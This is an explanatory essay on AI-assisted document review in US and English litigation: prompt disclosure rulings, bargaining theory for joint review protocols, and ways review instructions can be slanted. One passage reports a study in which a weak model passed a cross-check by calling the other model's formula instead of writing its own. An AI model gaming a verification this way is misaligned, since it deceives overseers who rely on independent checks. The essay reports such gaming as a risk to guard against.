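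Uber had to hand over a random sample of 300 unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Uber wanted to draw the sample from the model's output, but the FTC wanted it drawn from the initial seed set, because mistakes there would have affected everything that followed. Hixson agreed with the FTC, partly because Uber could produce that sample by 10 July, before the review was over. The FTC also wanted to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, but Hixson refused to change it 11 days before the production deadline.

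Uber objected that its training documents were work product because they would reveal how its lawyers thought. Hixson answered that, by that reasoning, the responsive documents would be work product too, and no review would ever produce anything. Uber had also cited *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), but Hixson noted that the judge in that case had ordered a sample of the same size.

A sample of 300 documents is good at exposing a consistent misreading. If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected one document in twenty, the FTC could expect to find about 15 errors in the sample, but it would probably find none if the rate were one in a thousand. The sample also tests only the reviewers' labels, so it could contain no errors even if the software later made its own mistakes.

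The two rulings are hard to fully reconcile. Berman and colleagues stress that Beeler held LinkedIn to the terms of its protocol, while Hixson allowed an inquiry into the process itself. Concern for the holder's secrets doesn't explain the difference, since 300 irrelevant documents reveal more about a company's business than an elusion rate does. Neither ruling binds other judges, and a holder and a seeker negotiating in the same district could each cite one of these two decisions from the same week.

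Hixson's solution is harder to apply to generative AI review, which has no seed set. A seeker could ask for the documents that the lawyers used to test their prompt, or for a sample of the null set, but no court has yet ruled that it would get either. Arnold & Porter welcomes *Schulte* because it sees generative AI as just "another predictive engine" in the usual workflow. But the material to inspect is different. Lawyers used to teach the system largely by labeling ordinary company documents, and now they do much of the teaching in a prompt they write themselves, which has a stronger claim to secrecy. If courts treat generative AI as TAR and also protect the prompt, seekers may see less of the new method than of the old one, even though the new instructions are in plain English.

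### When a prompt stays private

US law gives its strongest work product protection to material that reveals a lawyer's mental impressions, known as opinion work product. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by music publishers, the same California court decided in December 2025 that prompts written by lawyers could qualify. The publishers' side had used the prompts to investigate Anthropic's AI, and they reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question it.

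However, the publishers planned to use the investigation as evidence, including through witnesses, so the court held that Anthropic could obtain all the prompts and outputs that investigators and client witnesses had used in the investigation after the suit began, including failed attempts. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'*, quote the court's reasoning that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator. Five successful prompts out of eight attempts would suggest that the AI misbehaves readily, while five out of 5,000 would suggest that making it misbehave takes a lot of effort. Prompts that the lawyers had drafted stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them, but not if the lawyers had passed them to investigators or client witnesses.

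A holder could run into the same problem when it defends its review. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers test eight versions of their prompt, get recall figures between 55% and 91%, and tell the judge only about the 91%. The plaintiffs could cite *Concord* and ask for the other seven. They would also have a good statistical reason, because the best of eight scores on one small sample tends to overstate how well that prompt works. They might not succeed, since *Concord* concerned evidence about the merits of the case. But Berman and colleagues warn holders that any declaration giving insight into their prompts could invite a waiver argument.

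People who prompt an AI without a lawyer have a weaker claim to keep that material from the other side. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive who knew he was a target of a criminal investigation prepared documents with Claude and later sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the documents, partly because what users typed was not confidential under Claude's privacy policy. Arnold & Porter (2026) concludes that courts are applying their usual tests of confidentiality, purpose and whether the material reflects a lawyer's thinking. A court may grant only part of a request. When the AI company Midjourney asked Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. about their own use of AI, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data but found the broader requests irrelevant or protected,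 according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

None of these cases involved a prompt that decides which documents an opponent receives. Like the honey company's lawyers, Berman and colleagues compare such a prompt to guidance for human reviewers, but they don't know whether courts will accept the comparison. They are equally unsure about the AI's scores and explanations for each document, which no lawyer drafts but which result from a lawyer's instructions. A holder that refuses to share its prompt has a respectable argument, but no court has yet ruled directly on the question, so both sides have some reason to reach an agreement.

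### An expert's prompts

Experts who testify get less privacy. In the leading case, the party seeking documents used the AI, which reverses the usual roles. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, worked with a research assistant who used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from those the defendants had produced. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Shell wanted to know which documents the AI had selected and why.

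In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the expert's AI prompts. He reasoned that an expert's method is open to discovery and that narrowing down the documents was part of the method. CLF relied on an agreement with Shell that protected the expert's "notes, drafts, or communications". According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" to block relevant discovery, and that this one did not mention AI.

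CLF also said that it had nothing more to hand over because Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts. A court normally accepts such a statement if a party makes it in good faith. But the research assistant's declaration had mentioned prompts, which gave Shell an "evidence-backed reason" for doubt. A party trying to show that a production is incomplete might look for a similar contradiction.

CLF objected, and the district court suspended the order while it considered the objections. The ruling about an expert's incompletely recorded prompts, which Minerva26 reported on 2 December, comes from this case, now called *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*. In November 2026 District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections and added a second ground. Federal rules require an expert's report to state the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver counted the prompts as part of that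 basis. An expert's side should therefore disclose the prompts with the report, without waiting for a request. CLF has until 18 December to comply.

Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), written before Oliver's ruling, said there was little precedent for the May order. It warned of demands for every chat log and discarded draft, including ones nobody would ordinarily keep. That burden is real, but without disclosure, an expert could have described a company's history from a selection that the company had no way to question.

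The plaintiffs suing the manufacturer might argue that its AI is a sieve too. The comparison is limited, because lawyers who run a document review don't testify or offer opinions that need a basis. But they must sign a certificate that they made a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery notes that when nobody reads most of the documents, the reasonableness of the inquiry depends on the design of the prompt, the sampling and the records of validation. A judge who doubted the certificate might want to see all three.

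### England starts with a joint form

In England's Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, parties to a case with extensive disclosure must discuss their methods before the review begins. Practice Direction 57AD requires them to complete a joint Disclosure Review Document describing where each side keeps its documents and whether it intends to use technology-assisted review (TAR). The judge can settle any disagreements. The party seeking documents can therefore question the method without first proving a fault in the result. But the form mostly records plans, and it doesn't automatically entitle that party to an error rate.

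In *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which has its own rules, declined to require or forbid AI review. According to ComplexDiscovery, it saw nothing generally inappropriate in AI assisting human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex. In LinkedIn's review, people checked only samples, so AI had a larger role than in the use the tribunal described.

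### Who should bear the risk of a missing document

The party holding the documents has good arguments for writing its instructions without the other side's involvement. LinkedIn's lawyers can find out which team used Slack and what a project's code name was, and the plaintiffs mostly can't. Minerva26 notes that Beeler relied on the Sedona Principles for this point when refusing a separate request for text messages. Lawyers also need to write prompts candidly, and the manufacturer's lawyers may leave out who Dan is if they expect the plaintiffs to read the prompt. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) accordingly call *Schulte* "welcome guidance" in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*.

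The seeker's main argument is that the party best able to keep the AI from missing a document has the least to gain from doing so. If the AI misses the email about Dan, the manufacturer benefits and the plaintiffs may lose their case without learning why. The lawyers' certificate and the threat of sanctions give the manufacturer's side a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one when nobody is likely to discover the omission.

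The holder's arguments seem much stronger for prompts than for error figures. An elusion rate doesn't identify Dan, and reporting it leaves the choice of method with the holder. If the holder has already measured the rate, sending it costs almost nothing. The expense comes afterwards, because a plaintiff told that 3% of the withheld documents are responsive will want to know what they are. That dispute would at least be about something specific, as required under the rule against discovery on discovery.

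A more serious objection is that lawyers who might have to disclose a bad result may decide not to measure elusion at all. A court could avoid this by requiring the same test in every AI review, whether or not anyone has found a fault, much as the *Cerebras* parties did by agreement. *Schulte* weighs against such a requirement, so a plaintiff who wants the figures has to ask for them while the protocol is still a draft. Minerva26 gives the same advice because requesting parties have leverage at that stage and lose it later.

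## Turning two sets of aims into one text

The manufacturer and the plaintiffs may both prefer signing a protocol to arguing before a judge, and still disagree about nearly every line of it. Many texts would leave both sides better off than no deal, and they have to agree on one.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a deal between two parties. Each party's gain from a deal is measured against the disagreement point, the outcome each party expects if the talks fail. The deal with the largest product of the two gains is called the Nash bargaining solution.

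Suppose the manufacturer could offer its error figures alone, or the figures and the prompt. It prefers either to a dispute, because motions cost money and a judge might order something worse. With invented values for each outcome, the rule works like this:

| Outcome | Value to manufacturer | Value to plaintiffs | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 20 | |
| Error figures only | 58 | 40 | 8 × 20 = 160 |
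| Error figures and prompt | 54 | 55 | 4 × 35 = 140 |

Under Nash's rule, the manufacturer would hand over only the error figures. But if courts routinely ordered samples of rejected documents, having no agreement might be worth only 44 to the manufacturer and 30 to the plaintiffs. The products of the two sides' gains would then be 14 × 10 = 140 for the error figures alone and 10 × 25 = 250 with the prompt included, so the manufacturer would hand over the prompt as well, even though neither side's valuation of either deal has changed.

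Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It picks a deal that no other deal could improve on for one party without hurting the other, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. It gives the same answer whatever units each side uses to measure its gains, so nobody has to compare a plaintiff's satisfaction with a company's. Removing a deal it did not choose does not change its choice. These conditions do not make the result fair in any wider sense. As Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a party with a better fallback gets more, so it has a reason to exaggerate how good its fallback is.

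### One set of weights, if both sides expect the same things

A policy for a shared AI is Pareto optimal if no other policy would help one party without hurting the other. The economist John Harsanyi showed what such policies have in common when the parties hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Each one maximises the expected value of a fixed weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities (numbers for how much each values an outcome) and w₁ and w₂ are weights that never change.

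A policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities if no other policy helps one party without hurting the other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a short geometric argument for this. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The parties can always toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between two available points is also available, which makes the region of available points convex. Any point on the region's outer edge is therefore as far as one can go in some direction, and that direction gives the weights on the two parties' utilities.

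In document review, the weights turn into a cut-off. Say a responsive email is worth 10 to the plaintiffs, and an irrelevant one that leaves the building costs the manufacturer 2. If both sides agree that an email has probability p of being responsive, an AI that weights them equally should send it when 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means whenever p is above 17%. Doubling the manufacturer's weight raises the cut-off to 29%. Two sides that haggle over a threshold are thus haggling over whose interests count for more, even if they talk only about statistics. (The manufacturer would also like to keep the responsive emails, but it has no right to, so the sum leaves that wish out.)

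Harsanyi's result does not determine what the weights should be. Critch notes that a machine that served one party and ignored the other would also be Pareto optimal. The parties still need something like Nash's rule, or a judge, to choose among the Pareto optimal policies.

### Betting on who is right

Opponents seldom expect the same things. The manufacturer may sincerely believe that its prompt will find nearly everything, while the plaintiffs believe that it will miss a great deal. Critch showed that fixed weights are then inefficient. In a framework he called negotiable reinforcement learning, the shared machine should choose at each step the action a that maximises

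w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to those observations, given the actions the machine had taken. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility party 1 would now expect from action a under its own beliefs. The machine therefore multiplies each party's starting weight by how well that party predicted events. If the parties share their beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

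The proof uses an imaginary coin toss that decides, before anything happens, which party's beliefs about the world are true and whose utility counts. To do well on average, a machine would use its observations to work out how the coin had landed. The policy that is best in this imagined world is also Pareto optimal for the two real parties.

Suppose the two sides disagree over who will control a second round of review. Full control is worth 1 to either side and half control is worth 0.5. A neutral expert will soon read a sample of the withheld emails. The manufacturer is 90% sure that the expert will find an elusion rate of 3% or less, and the plaintiffs are 90% sure that the expert will find a higher rate. If they split control evenly, each gets 0.5. If they agree that whoever predicted the rate correctly takes full control, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

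The formula leads to the same deal. The manufacturer and the plaintiffs each start with a weight of 0.5. If the expert reports 1.2%, the manufacturer's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the plaintiffs' becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The manufacturer's weight is now nine times the plaintiffs', so the manufacturer gets control.

Critch and Russell give the example of a cake of unknown colour, where half the cake is worth 20 to each person and the whole cake 30. These values favour sharing, but two people who are each 90% sure of opposite colours still do better by betting the whole cake on its colour, which gives each an expected 27 instead of 20. A machine that gives their interests fixed weights cannot follow that policy, because it always halves the cake if the weights are roughly equal and gives it to the same person, whatever its colour, if they are lopsided. If the two people were only 60%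 sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and a machine that started from equal weights would cut the cake in half.

Each side expects 0.9, but there is only 1 to hand out, and one side will end up with nothing. Both sides will still sign the bet because each expects to win it. The *Cerebras* protocol already contains half of such a bet, a 3% limit on elusion with no fixed remedy. The parties could have agreed that if elusion was above 3%, the cut-off would drop by one level, and that if it was below 1%, the plaintiffs would give up any further samples.

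### The loser's second thoughts

After the expert has reported, the side that was wrong has a deal worth 0 and knows it could have had 0.5, so it will look for a reason to reopen the terms. Critch and Russell accept that their approach helps only if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) observed this in a small simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent moved across a grid for two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed that every move would succeed, while the second gave each move an 80% chance of success. In a world without failures, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. Each successful move multiplied that party's relative weight by 0.8, so after eight moves the weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting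 value, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal. At each step, the researchers estimated the payoff the second party would expect if it kept its beliefs. This estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply.

In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the party that had considered failure impossible immediately lost all its weight. Under the formula, it could never regain any. A party that overstates its certainty to sound convincing takes the same risk.

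Litigants are fairly well protected against a loser who abandons the deal, because a signed protocol is a court order, though the loser can ask the judge to change it. The two nations Critch and Russell had in mind would have no such judge, and they might race to build rival AI systems if they could not agree on how to run a shared one. Making the bet smaller is one way to keep the loser in the deal. If the winner gets 0.8 and the loser gets 0.2, each side in the example still expects 0.74.

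Betting is riskier for the plaintiffs than the example suggests, because the theory assumes that each party knows what the other believes and disagrees anyway. Critch lists the case where one side has information the other lacks as an open problem. The manufacturer has read its own emails, so if it offers to bet heavily on a low elusion rate, the plaintiffs should treat the offer as evidence about the emails and perhaps decline. The manufacturer must also have no way to influence the result, so its own lawyers cannot judge the sample.

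### Who holds the pen

Theory describes which deals are worth having, but the parties still have to write the text. Usually the party that holds the documents drafts it and the party that seeks them comments, as in Relativity's story about the honey company. The drafting then falls to the side that knows more, since only the manufacturer's lawyers know who Dan is. But the plaintiffs can respond only to what is in the draft, and any phrase they don't challenge stays in. The manufacturer could be required to answer each comment in writing, which would take little effort and let the plaintiffs see which suggestions it had adopted.

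A neutral drafter could solve the problem of Dan. The manufacturer could tell the drafter in confidence that Dan is the rival's head of sales, and the drafter could put this in a prompt that the plaintiffs never read. The plaintiffs would then receive the email without being told about Dan in advance. However, the drafter would know only what the manufacturer chose to mention, and someone would have to pay for the weeks it takes to learn the case. The plaintiffs would also have to trust a text they could not see, so they would need to test its results.

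In the third procedure, each side submits a complete draft and the judge must pick one unchanged. Major League Baseball settles salary disputes this way. If a judge can blend the two drafts, as judges in discovery disputes normally can, both sides have a reason to exaggerate because they expect a result somewhere in the middle. If the judge must pick one, an extreme draft will probably lose to a moderate one, so each side has a reason to write something the judge would find sensible.

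Having a judge choose between two complete drafts works better for a salary, which is one number, than for a prompt of a page or two. The better prompt may contain one bad exclusion that the judge has to accept with the rest. Letting the judge choose section by section would help, though the sections have to fit together. The judge may also find it hard to predict how a model will respond to a phrase. Running both drafts on the same few hundred emails would show where they differ in practice.

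### Two prompts and a pile of conflicts

The parties could also run both prompts on all the documents instead of agreeing on a common text. Suppose the manufacturer's prompt flags 40,000 of the million emails, the plaintiffs' prompt flags 60,000, and both flag 30,000 of the same emails. That leaves 40,000 in dispute for people to read, 10,000 flagged only by the manufacturer's prompt and 30,000 only by the plaintiffs'. At the pace of the conventional review in the Redgrave study, reading them would take about 1,000 hours. But the manufacturer could hardly refuse to produce emails that its own prompt had marked as responsive, so the dispute may concern only the 30,000 that the plaintiffs' prompt alone flagged, which would take about 750 hours.

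With a neutral operator, neither side would have to show its prompt to the other. The manufacturer could name Dan freely, and the plaintiffs could describe their theory of the case. But the plaintiffs would have a strong incentive to flag too much. If their prompt flagged 600,000 emails, it would create more than half a million conflicts at the manufacturer's expense. The agreement would need a cap, or a rule that the plaintiffs pay for reading any disputed email that turns out to be irrelevant. The readers would also need a standard to apply, so the parties would still have to argue about what the request means, but at least they would be arguing about particular emails.

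There could be many conflicts even if both sides wrote their prompts honestly. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two copies of GPT-4.1-mini turn the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials into precise numerical conditions. One copy followed the exact wording, the other inferred what the doctors meant, and software checked whether the two versions matched. They matched in 54 of 91 usable cases (59.3%). In 26.4% of cases the copies contradicted each other about the same condition, and in 14.3% one captured conditions that the other missed.

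Part of that gap must come from the prompts, since one asked for the literal text and the other for its purpose. This makes the experiment fairly similar to two opponents reading one request. A newer pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed even less often, at 34.4%. These rates won't carry over to email review, because a single differing number prevented a match in Maji's test, while in email review the model gives one overall judgment on each document.

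Maji's experiments also show that two supposedly separate readings can easily lose their independence. In an early version, both models worked from the same list of already extracted facts, so they were never in a position to disagree, and 50 of 52 cases passed at the first attempt. In a later run, a weak model passed the check by calling the other model's formula instead of writing its own. An operator who runs two prompts on the manufacturer's emails therefore has to make sure that neither run has access to the other's labels.

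### Trying out the wording before anyone signs

Whichever procedure they use, the parties can test a draft on borderline cases before it binds them. Each side might write twenty short emails that it considers hard to classify, such as one in which a manager forwards a rival's public price list, one in which managers from the two companies arrange a round of golf, and one that says, "They'll hold at 40 if we do." Because the emails are invented, the plaintiffs can see all of them without learning any secrets. Each side's lawyers then label all forty independently, and the model labels them several times using the draft prompt.

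If the lawyers label a case the same way but the model labels it differently, the prompt needs work. If the lawyers disagree, better wording cannot help until they decide what they mean, and it's better to find that out before the model has processed a million emails. The parties should withhold some cases from whoever revises the prompt, because a prompt adjusted until it passes forty examples may work well only on those forty. They can also attach the labelled cases to the protocol, so that a judge could consult them in a later dispute. However, the test covers only situations that somebody thought of.

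In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a system in which an AI agent can act only after a program has checked its proof that the action complies with the contract. For terms that call for judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties appoint an "expert" at signing, which can be a particular model with a particular prompt, and its verdict is treated as true. In their travel example, an agency's agent requests a new rating for a hotel after an unfavorable one, but receives the rating already on record. Document review could also use the rule that the first rating stands. Scores near the cut-off can change between runs, so an operator who could rerun an awkward email might do so until its score fell below the cut-off.

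Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that strict enforcement cannot repair a contract with the wrong terms. Their example travel contract caps spending at €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and counts the job as finished when there is a booking for each of three nights and a visa. Its formulas do not include a destination, so the agency could satisfy them and collect its fee even if the three hotels were in distant cities.

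Parties can search for such results before they sign. Each side, or a model working for it, tries to think of outcomes that fit every word of the draft but that it would reject. If the draft covers "agreements with competitors on prices", the plaintiffs might imagine an email that reports what Dan intends to charge but mentions no agreement. If it covers "any contact with competitors", the manufacturer might point to ten thousand invitations to trade fairs. The search can also expose wording that one side has deliberately slanted, if the other side thinks of the right example.

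### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

If both sides' prompts, or two independent readings of one prompt, give the same answer on every test email, that is weaker evidence than it seems. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) studied this problem in software and hardware design. The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) has separate language models translate a written request into precise rules, without seeing each other's work, and then searches for a case that one translation allows and the other forbids. Any such case shows that at least one translation is wrong. If there is none, both could still be wrong in the same way.

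One request was for a shop's checkout function. Shipping had to be free from $50, and adding items could never lower the total. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50 cart costs $50. Three language models detected the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each model's code broke one of the customer's rules but passed all the tests the model had written for it, which numbered between 134 and 745 per model.

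Shashank planted a conflict in each of ten such tasks. In nine of them, all three models resolved the conflict the same way, so comparing their programs would have shown complete agreement. Relying on the models' own tests would have meant approving all 33 violations of the requests. FCP found nine of the ten conflicts before any code was written. It approved three violations, all in one task where both translations and all three models had resolved the same ambiguity the same way.

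Comparing two readings of the emails can't reveal the errors they share. If each reading is wrong about 10% of emails and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1%, but if they make the same errors, both will be wrong about the full 10%. Two prompts that run on the same model probably share some errors. Opposing parties want different results, so they are less likely than Shashank's models to be biased in the same direction, but they can still be unaware of the same facts. In the example with two prompts, neither side flagged 930,000 emails, and the email about Dan will be among them if the manufacturer left Dan out and the plaintiffs had never heard of him.

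The conflicts are more useful. For the checkout request, FCP produced three questions for the customer, including which rule should give way at the threshold. Opposing lawyers could likewise turn each kind of conflict into a question, such as whether a rival's public price list counts. The customer presumably knows what they wanted, but two opponents will often give opposite answers and then need a compromise or a judge.

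### Confirming what the AI understood

Parties can also check whether an AI has understood them before it makes a judgment. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, has built this check into its AI arbitrator. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA has since added commercial disputes. Both sides must agree to use the service.

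Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI summarises them. The parties then confirm or edit the summaries, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains. Next, the AI produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties can comment on this account, and their comments go to a human arbitrator. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award only after these steps. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow the human arbitrator to approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

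The order of these steps is sensible. If the AI records a builder's $80,000 claim for extra work as $8,000, the builder can easily see the error and correct it before it affects anything else. Tracing it back from a finished award would be much harder. The check also works between opponents, because each side can best judge whether a summary of its own claims is accurate.

But the parties confirm only what goes into the analysis. They don't write the AI's instructions. They also don't see its analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so they have to rely on the human arbitrator to catch bad reasoning. Opponents in a document review could also have the model restate the criteria in its own words before the run. They would still need the test emails, since a model might restate a rule correctly but apply it badly.

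Some faults in the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) system show why it is worth checking the inputs. The AAA's *Release Notes* from July 2026 warn that a case summary may fail to appear, and that a page of case highlights may wrongly indicate that the claimant never filed a position statement. The AAA asks users who notice either problem to get in touch so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

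## How instructions can be tilted

A slanted choice in joint instructions can look like a routine administrative detail. It favors the same side in every document, whereas a case summary missing from an arbitration hurts whichever party it happens to concern.

A patent dispute that involved no AI shows how much can depend on a few documents. Qualcomm sued Broadcom, and Broadcom argued that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team (JVT). Qualcomm denied taking part. At trial, Broadcom exposed Qualcomm's failure to produce 21 emails that the group's mailing list had sent to a Qualcomm employee. New searches then uncovered thousands of other relevant documents. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha and colleagues use this case to work out how someone could have hidden those 21 emails during a technology-assisted review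 (TAR).

They find weaknesses at every stage, from the choice of training examples to the final figures, but tested few of them. They ran one small simulation and one demonstration with an email saved as an image. They infer the rest from research on other uses of machine learning, such as speech recognition and medical imaging.

### Which documents reach the model

The parties have to agree whose files the AI will read and from which dates. In the price-fixing case, the manufacturer might make the reasonable-sounding proposal to start in January, when prices rose. This would leave out the autumn, when the managers would have made the deal. The manufacturer might also propose to skip emails of fewer than fifteen words because they contain little for the model to analyze. This would exclude a ten-word email such as "Spoke to Dan. They'll hold at 40 if we do", which could be evidence of the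 deal.

Removing duplicates usually helps both sides, but the definition of a duplicate can favor one of them. In *Oracle v. Google*, a backup system had saved eight drafts of an email that Google wanted to withhold from Oracle as work product. The drafts lacked the usual signs of a privileged document, so Google's screening software let them through. A rule that kept only the final version of each email would have prevented that mistake. In another case, the same rule could remove evidence the other side needs, such as a draft in which a manager wrote "as agreed with Dan" and then deleted the phrase.

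Excluding certain file types can favour one side for the same reason. If the manufacturer's staff discussed prices mostly in spreadsheets or chat messages, excluding those files on technical grounds would protect the manufacturer far more than excluding photographs. Scanned pages are a less obvious risk, because they may stay in the review but lose some of their text. Guha and colleagues demonstrated this by saving an email as a compressed image and running text-recognition software on it. The software missed a whole line, and after small edits to the image it missed almost every mention of the JVT. Outdated software can cause similar losses by accident. A language model that receives only the extracted text cannot take the missing words into account.

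Another TAR weakness applies only partly to language models. Some TAR programs keep the 20,000 or so most common words and treat every other word as the same unknown one, so they cannot use "JVT" to find anything if it is too rare to make the list. Language models don't discard rare words, but a model may not connect an internal code name to what it refers to, so leaving the name out of the prompt can have much the same effect.

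Companies can also influence a review years before anyone sues them. Guha and colleagues cite a news report that Google trained its employees to avoid phrases such as "barrier to entry" and "network effects", which matter in antitrust cases. Searches for those phrases would find few relevant documents. A model that reads for meaning should find more, but only among documents that search terms have not already removed.

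### Two filters in a row

Suppose 1,000 of the manufacturer's emails are responsive. The search terms find 80% of them, and the AI would find 85% if it read them all. With layering, an email has to pass both filters. If the AI is equally likely to miss an email whether or not the search terms found it, it finds 85% of the 800 emails that reach it, which is 680, so the combined recall is 68%.

The loss depends on how far the misses overlap:

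| Which 150 emails the AI would miss | Emails that pass both filters | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only emails that the search terms found | 650 | 65% |
| A random selection | 680 | 68% |
| Only emails that the search terms missed too | 800 | 80% |

The loss is smaller when both filters struggle with the same emails, such as terse or badly misspelt ones, and larger when each filter is good at what the other does badly. For example, search terms reliably find a product code deep in a long contract, which a model may misjudge, while a model can recognise slang that nobody thought to put in the search terms. Two filters like these would work well if an email had to pass only one of them. With independent misses, they would find 97% of the responsive emails, although they would also let through more irrelevant ones.

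A holder can hide the loss by running its search terms, applying the AI to what is left and reporting recall only for that smaller set. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano describe this move in a later chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*. In the example, the holder would report 85%, which is true of the emails that the AI read. But the search terms had already lost 200 responsive emails, so recall for the whole collection is 68%. This calculation doesn't assume that the two filters are independent, because the 85% already describes the emails that passed the first one. The *Cerebras* protocol guards against this move by letting the seeker sample what each filter excluded.

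Human reviewers can also filter out relevant documents. In the Redgrave study, the 88% recall for Relativity aiR counted everything that the tool selected, but the 64% for the older software counted only documents that the human reviewers had also accepted. When Cormack and Grossman compared the two methods with human reviewers having the final say over both or over neither, most of the difference disappeared. A clause that has people check the AI's selections before production may therefore reduce what the plaintiffs receive, even if it sounds like extra care on their behalf. It favours the holder if the reviewers can remove documents but never look for ones that the AI missed.

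### Two readings of "safety concerns"

Suppose a family sues the maker of an electric heater and requests all documents "about safety concerns". The maker's lawyers turn this into a prompt: "A document is relevant if its author expresses concern that the heater could injure someone." The family's lawyers would prefer "A document is relevant if it contains information on whether the heater could injure someone, even if nobody expresses concern." Both are plausible readings of the request, but they give different results for many documents.

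| Document | Maker's prompt | Family's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer warns that the casing could burn a child | Relevant | Relevant |
| A test log shows the casing at 94°C against a limit of 85°C, without comment | Not relevant | Relevant |
| A list of returned heaters has 212 entries for "burning smell" | Not relevant | Relevant |
| A manager asks for "thermal event" instead of "fire" in a report | Probably not relevant | Relevant |
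| An employee writes, "I wouldn't leave mine on overnight" | Unclear | Relevant |
| A purchasing clerk orders 5,000 thermostats | Not relevant | Arguably relevant |

The maker's prompt would miss emails from employees who were careful never to say they were worried. The manager who wanted "fire" out of the report may have been the most worried person in the company, but the email expresses no concern. The family's prompt is too broad. A thermostat has some bearing on whether a heater is dangerous, so the maker might have to hand over years of routine thermostat orders.

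A fairer prompt would name the kinds of document in dispute. It could exclude ordinary purchasing and include test results outside the limits, returns due to heat or smell, and changes to the wording of safety reports. But the family's lawyers can ask for the list of returns only if they guess that it exists.

People can also read a request differently without wanting to favour anyone. Cormack and Grossman point out that the Redgrave study's prompt writer, first-pass reviewers and expert had different ideas of what was responsive. The expert's judgment decided the scores, so a good score partly reflected that someone's reading happened to be close to the expert's.

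### How far the wording moves the result

The two heater prompts differ in meaning, but even prompts that mean the same thing can give different results. An operator who tries enough of them can choose one that gives the result they want.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can affect conclusions in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets that already had human labels. One task was to decide whether sentences from British party manifestos leaned left or right on economics. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, including paraphrases, and obtained 13 million labels. They then checked 2,361 conclusions, such as whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion drawn from a model's labels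 as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from the human labels.

The best models gave the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Someone who deliberately chose the model and prompt could get a wrong conclusion far more often. Where the human labels showed no real difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the rates for false and hidden differences to roughly 70%, so someone using only those models could still usually produce either error.

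These percentages won't carry over directly to document review. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are much weaker than current models, and stronger models in the study made fewer mistakes. The researchers also varied the model and the prompt together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of wording. But even accurate labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions. In one task fairly close to document review, sorting tweets by relevance, some labels scored 96% on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, yet 16% of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

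The most common errors were near the line between a significant and an insignificant result. A review with a recall target has a similar line. If reasonable prompts give recall estimates between 70% and 80% on the test sample and the target is 75%, the holder can pass by choosing a prompt that meets the target. It could also choose the passing prompt that finds the fewest damaging emails.

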